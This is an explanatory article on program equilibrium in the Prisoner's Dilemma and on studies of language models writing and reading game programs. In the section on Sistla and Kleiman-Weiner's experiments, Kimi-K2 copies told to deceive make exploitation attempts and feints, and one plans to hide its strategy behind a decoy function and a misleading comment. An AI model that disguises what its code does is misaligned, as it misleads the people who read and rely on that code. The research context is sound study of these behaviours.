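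The first three programs earn the same and DefectBot earns less, so neither player can gain by switching. Each player's expected payoff is 1.9, the same as in a match between two FairBots. About 99% of matches end in mutual cooperation, and in the other 1% a PrudentBot exploits a CooperateBot.

CooperateBot saves 0.1 by not searching, but loses 0.1 on average to PrudentBots. PrudentBot pays 0.1 more than FairBot and gains 0.1 on average from CooperateBots. In general, CooperateBot and FairBot do equally well if the probability of PrudentBot is

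c / (R − S),

and FairBot and PrudentBot do equally well if the probability of CooperateBot is

c / (T − R).

The sucker payoff (S) appears only in the first formula. If S falls from 0 to −8, the probability of PrudentBot falls from 5% to 1%, because CooperateBot's player now loses 10 instead of 2 from each exploitation. The probability of CooperateBot stays at 10%. A lower sucker payoff therefore reduces the number of exploiters needed for the equilibrium, but not the number of exploitable programs in it. A higher temptation payoff (T) does reduce the number of exploitable programs. If T rises to 5, the probability of CooperateBot falls to about 3.3%.

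With the standard payoffs, the mixture is an equilibrium for any c up to 1/3. Above that, the mixture would need so many CooperateBots to offset the deduction from PrudentBot's payoff that DefectBot would do better than all three programs.

No other modal agent can earn more than 1.9 against the mixture either. PrudentBot already earns the most that any modal agent can from each of the three opponents, so a better program would have to cost less than PrudentBot. Only CooperateBot and DefectBot cost nothing. To do better, a program that costs 0.1 would have to reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. The earlier argument rules this out for programs that refer only to themselves and their opponents, and a similar argument rules it out for the other programs with only one level of □.

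For c = 0.1, the game with these four programs has two other equilibria. In one, both players submit DefectBot. In the other, each submits DefectBot with probability 90% and FairBot with probability 10%. Each player earns 1 in both equilibria.

A population may also fail to settle at the cooperative mixture, even if it starts near it. When PrudentBots are rare, CooperateBots spread because they lose no payoff to searching. PrudentBots then become more common by exploiting them. Once CooperateBots are scarce, PrudentBot's second search loses more payoff than it gains, and FairBots replace PrudentBots. With the standard payoffs, these cycles slowly grow. A few DefectBots could do better than FairBots only while CooperateBots made up more than 45% of the population. Mutual defection is stable. In a population of DefectBots and FairBots, FairBots decline if they make up less than 10%, because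 they meet each other too rarely to make up for the payoff they lose by searching.

### PrudentBot with limited searches

The results above assume that PrudentBot can search through infinitely many proofs. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues claimed that all their theorems would also hold for programs with limited searches, given the right parameters. In 2022 Critch and colleagues found it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to show this for every modal agent, and they listed as an open problem whether a PrudentBot with limited computation exists. They thought existing methods might be enough to design one, but that doing so might require more general advances in logic.

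Duclaux and colleagues explain that PrudentBot's second search often has to find a proof that another program's search fails. With unlimited searches, PA+1 can supply this proof. With limited searches, in their view, the only option is to allow longer proofs. If both of PrudentBot's searches have the same bound k as its opponent's, PrudentBot may not be able to find the proof it needs. Whether it can depends on how long a proof must be to show that a limited search fails, which is an open question.

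A much larger bound for the second search seems to avoid this question. The following argument is a sketch, not a published proof. Suppose the first search has bound k and the second has a bound K large enough to allow a proof that checks every string of up to k characters.

1. This PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because its first search fails. A proof that checks every string can confirm this, and it fits within K characters.
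2. When PrudentBot plays a copy of itself, its first search has to show, within k characters, that the copy's second search succeeds. It doesn't have to write out the long proof from step 1, because a short argument shows that a suitable proof exists. If the system can prove a contradiction within about k characters, it can prove anything. If it can't, the check in step 1 succeeds.
3. A short enough proof that both copies cooperate would therefore make them cooperate. By the parametric bounded Löb theorem, they do cooperate once k is large enough.

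This program would be unexploitable and would defect against CooperateBot, but its second search would be far longer than DUPOC(k)'s. Even for k = 10, a proof that checked about 10²⁰ strings one by one would need more than 10²⁰ characters, and the program would have to search through all strings of that length. It would also fail to cooperate with some programs that cooperate with FairBot. For example, if the bound j were far above K, PrudentBot couldn't prove that DUPOC(j) defects against DefectBot, so both players would earn 1 instead of 2.

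## Programs written by language models

Researchers designed the programs described so far and proved how they behave. Large language models can also write programs for this game, usually without proving anything about them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well these models read and write such programs.

### Predicting what a program will do

The reading test used 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the iterated (repeated) Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the twelve models.

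| Model | Original code | Comments removed and names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small | 79.7 | 73.9 |

Every model except o4-mini, which reasons without being asked, was told to think step by step. Without that instruction, Mistral Small got only 40.2% right on the original code. The models also did worse on the 85 programs that randomise. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

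The test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise an exploitable program, because the correct answer is "yes" for both CooperateBot and tit for tat, which each cooperate for ten rounds with a cooperator. DefectBot exploits CooperateBot in every round but tit for tat only in the first. The best models also misread about one program in eight, and in an actual game, an opponent could deliberately submit the kind of program that models misread.

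### Ten rounds instead of one

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used only Kimi-K2 for the matches. Two copies of the model faced each other over ten stages. In each stage, each copy described a strategy in English and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each copy could read its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The programs also received each other's current source code while they played.

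A program in this setting can respond to its opponent's earlier moves, and a model can respond to exploitation by rewriting its program for the next stage. Both abilities give players a reason to cooperate that the one-shot game lacks.

Each copy of Kimi-K2 had one of three instructions:

- **Payoff-maximising:** maximise your score and defend it.
- **Cooperative:** maximise your score as cooperatively as you can, without deceiving or harming your opponent, but defend yourself if necessary.
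- **Deceptive:** maximise your score, and mislead your opponent where that helps, for example through the way your code looks.

The cooperative copies lost only a moderate amount of their payoff to the other two types. All three types generally earned the most when their opponent was cooperative. The deceptive copies didn't do much better than their opponents.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs from the second stage onwards. It labelled a program an "exploitation attempt" if it tried to exploit a weakness in the opponent's previous program, and a "feint" if it seemed mainly meant to mislead. The deceptive copies made the most exploitation attempts and were the only ones to use feints often. The cooperative copies mostly wrote defences against their opponents' previous programs. The labels are based on what each program seemed designed to do, so they don't measure how often one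 program defected while the other cooperated.

Most programs changed in response to the opponent. GPT-4o classified 9.9% of cases as showing no such response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. They examined their opponents' source code much less after the first stage.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these simple strategies nearly optimal and difficult to exploit. But tit for tat can't punish a defection in the last round, and Kimi-K2 was given the number of rounds. With the standard payoffs, two tit-for-tat programs earn 20 each over ten rounds. An opponent that cooperates with tit for tat nine times and then defects earns 9 × 2 + 3 = 21, so two tit-for-tat programs are not an equilibrium. (The experiment used T = 5 and R = 3, so the gain was 2 instead of 1.) A program that checks source code can prevent this. If CliqueBot made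 its usual comparison in every round, it would always cooperate with its copies and limit any other program to 10.

### A program for the Coin Game

The models also played the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid that always contains one red coin and one blue coin. A player gets 1 point for collecting either coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A player cooperates by collecting only coins of their own colour and defects by collecting both colours.

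Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner publish one program in full, which a deceptive copy wrote in the ninth stage as the blue player. The copy had noticed that its opponent's previous program always moved towards a coin by a fixed rule and didn't react to blue's code. It planned to predict red's next move, choose the best reply, and hide this behind a decoy function and a misleading comment.

The finished program contains neither the decoy nor the comment. It does predict red's move, but the prediction has no effect on what it does. For each move blue could make, the program adds up blue's gains and subtracts red's predicted gains. The function that predicts red's move ignores where blue is going, so the program subtracts the same amount every time. The program counts a red coin as 2 and a blue coin as 1, which reduces its rule to this:

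```
if the red coin is one step away:     take it
else if the blue coin is one step away: take it
else:                                 make the first move on the list
```

The program also never uses the opponent's source code, which it is given. It takes red's coin whenever it can, whoever the opponent is. Like DefectBot, it is trivially unexploitable because it never adopts the cooperative policy.

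Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, being unexploitable doesn't protect the program's player here, because the red player can still take blue coins, and the program's player loses 2 points each time. If two players each collect half of the coins of each colour, their gains and losses cancel out, for an average score of 0.

### Cooperating with similar programs

In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to follow a looser version of CliqueBot's rule by cooperating with similar programs. In each of ten runs, two copies of the model wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

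The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, or 342 out of 400. After rounds in which both programs had cooperated, they cooperated 305 times out of 306. In the remaining 94 moves, which include the first moves of each match, they cooperated 37 times.

This doesn't show that comparing source code helped. The instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback, and two tit-for-tat programs would have cooperated in every round. The programs also never faced an opponent designed to exploit them.

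The instructions suggested other rough tests, such as counting how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code. A program that relies on such a count is exploitable, because an opponent can repeat "COOPERATE" many times in text that doesn't affect its moves.

### Which instructions spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate how a population of the three types of Kimi-K2 would change if types that earned more became more common. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising type replaced the other two. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

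The calculation follows the three instructions, not the individual programs, so it doesn't show how exploitable programs fared. It also compares each type only with the other two, not with programs that Kimi-K2 never wrote. A population of cooperative copies could therefore be stable in the calculation even if all its programs were exploitable.

### Writing a program for one opponent

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a method in which a language model reads the opponent's code and writes the best reply it can. The model then revises its program using the payoff it earned and the results of tests that check whether the code runs. Each player repeats this process against the other's latest program.

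The paper tests the method on several coordination games and on Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative task in a grid world. Players in a coordination game do best when their choices fit together, so good results in these games give little evidence that a program can resist exploitation.

The paper's appendix proves that two FairBots form an equilibrium, but the proof doesn't cover the programs the model writes. The paper presents its method as a relaxation of formal verification, in which the model serves as an "approximate interpreter" of the opponent's code.

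Feedback from a single opponent also gives the model no reason to prefer an unexploitable program. Suppose the method were applied to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and the opponent submitted FairBot. CooperateBot and FairBot would each earn 2 against it, so the model might choose CooperateBot. The opponent's best reply would then be DefectBot.

*RevengeBench* (2026) tests a fixed program by having a language model write opponents for it. The model revises its program over five rounds of 30 simulations each. It sees the fixed program's code, a reconstruction of it, or only the rules of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a search like this could prove a program exploitable by finding an opponent that exploits it, but a failed search wouldn't prove the program unexploitable. The instructions also discourage tricks that work only against the fixed program's exact code, although one such trick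 is enough to make a program exploitable.

### A tournament between people's programs

In 2013 the online forum LessWrong held a one-shot tournament for programs written by people. The tournament used the standard payoffs, and each program read its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to move. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries, and each played every other entry once.

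The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner, which defected about 80% of the time, scored 39. A commenter ran the tournament another 100 times to reduce the effect of luck, and those three programs came third, sixth and seventh on average. The table shows some of the averages.

| Entry | Behaviour | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with the three CooperateBots | 37.08 | 1 |
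| selbram | Defected in every match of the original tournament | 36.15 | 2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected about 80% of the time, at random | 34.95 | 3 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 26.06 to 26.12 | 16 to 18 |

If every match had ended in mutual cooperation, each program would have scored 40, more than any of them actually scored. The leading programs did well by defecting because many of their opponents were exploitable. If selbram's program always defected, its average of 36.15 means about eight of its 20 opponents cooperated with it in a typical run. Another commenter checked the programs that had cooperated with it in the original tournament and found that all but two would always cooperate with DefectBot.

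The program that came last searched its opponent's code for words such as "quine" and "eval". It would have cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot's code contains none of them.

One entrant ran a practice tournament against the strategies being discussed on the forum, many of which checked whether their opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. CooperateBot ranked fairly high, and the entrant then chose it. In the real tournament it met different opponents and did badly. An unexploitable program would have scored at least 20 no matter what the others submitted.

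### Strategies written in English

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short English documents that a language model interprets. In each round, one player can either share 60 units equally with the other or take them all. The model reads both players' documents and makes this choice by following that player's strategy.

Each pair of strategies plays two rounds, so that each player decides once. Glass measures payoffs on a logarithmic scale, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The two rounds together then form a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T ≈ 7.54, R ≈ 6.87, P ≈ 4.11 and S ≈ 3.43.

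Glass tested nine strategies, with Claude Opus 4.6 making the decisions. He calls a strategy exploited if it shares with an opponent that takes from it. The table, based on his record of all 81 decisions, lists which strategies exploit each one.

| Strategy | Exploited by | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | None | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | None | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | None | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Chivalry | 56.3 |
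| Anti-exploiter | Cooperation coalition | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Cooperation coalition | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Cooperation coalition, Chivalry | 52.9 |
| Generous (always shares) | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 48.1 |
| Selfish (always takes) | None | 40.4 |

The top three strategies are the only ones that share with some opponents and are not exploited by any of the nine. Mirror shares exactly when its opponent would share with it. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, just as PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, and also takes from strategies it classifies as sharing too readily with exploiters. Chivalry does to each opponent what that opponent would do to Generous.

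When Mirror plays a copy of itself, both sharing and taking are consistent with its rule. Two FairBots face the same ambiguity, and Löb's theorem proves that they cooperate. For Mirror, the model picked sharing without a proof. In Glass's view, the author of such a strategy would want the copies to share.

Mirror's safety also depends on whether the model correctly predicts what the opponent would do, whereas FairBot's depends on a sound proof system. Glass had two other models repeat the 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus on 78. Another model stood in for Fable in eight rounds. This agreement is reassuring for these nine documents, but it doesn't rule out an opponent whose document misleads all three models.

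### Submitting a proof with the program

A commenter on the 2013 tournament suggested that entrants could submit proofs about their programs, which the tournament's software would check. Opponents could then rely on the proven facts without analysing the code themselves.

Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs in this way whether a person or a language model wrote them. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that such checks could also help train models to write proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't use formal verification and leave open whether code written by language models could meet this standard. The proof would be short for a program as simple as CliqueBot.
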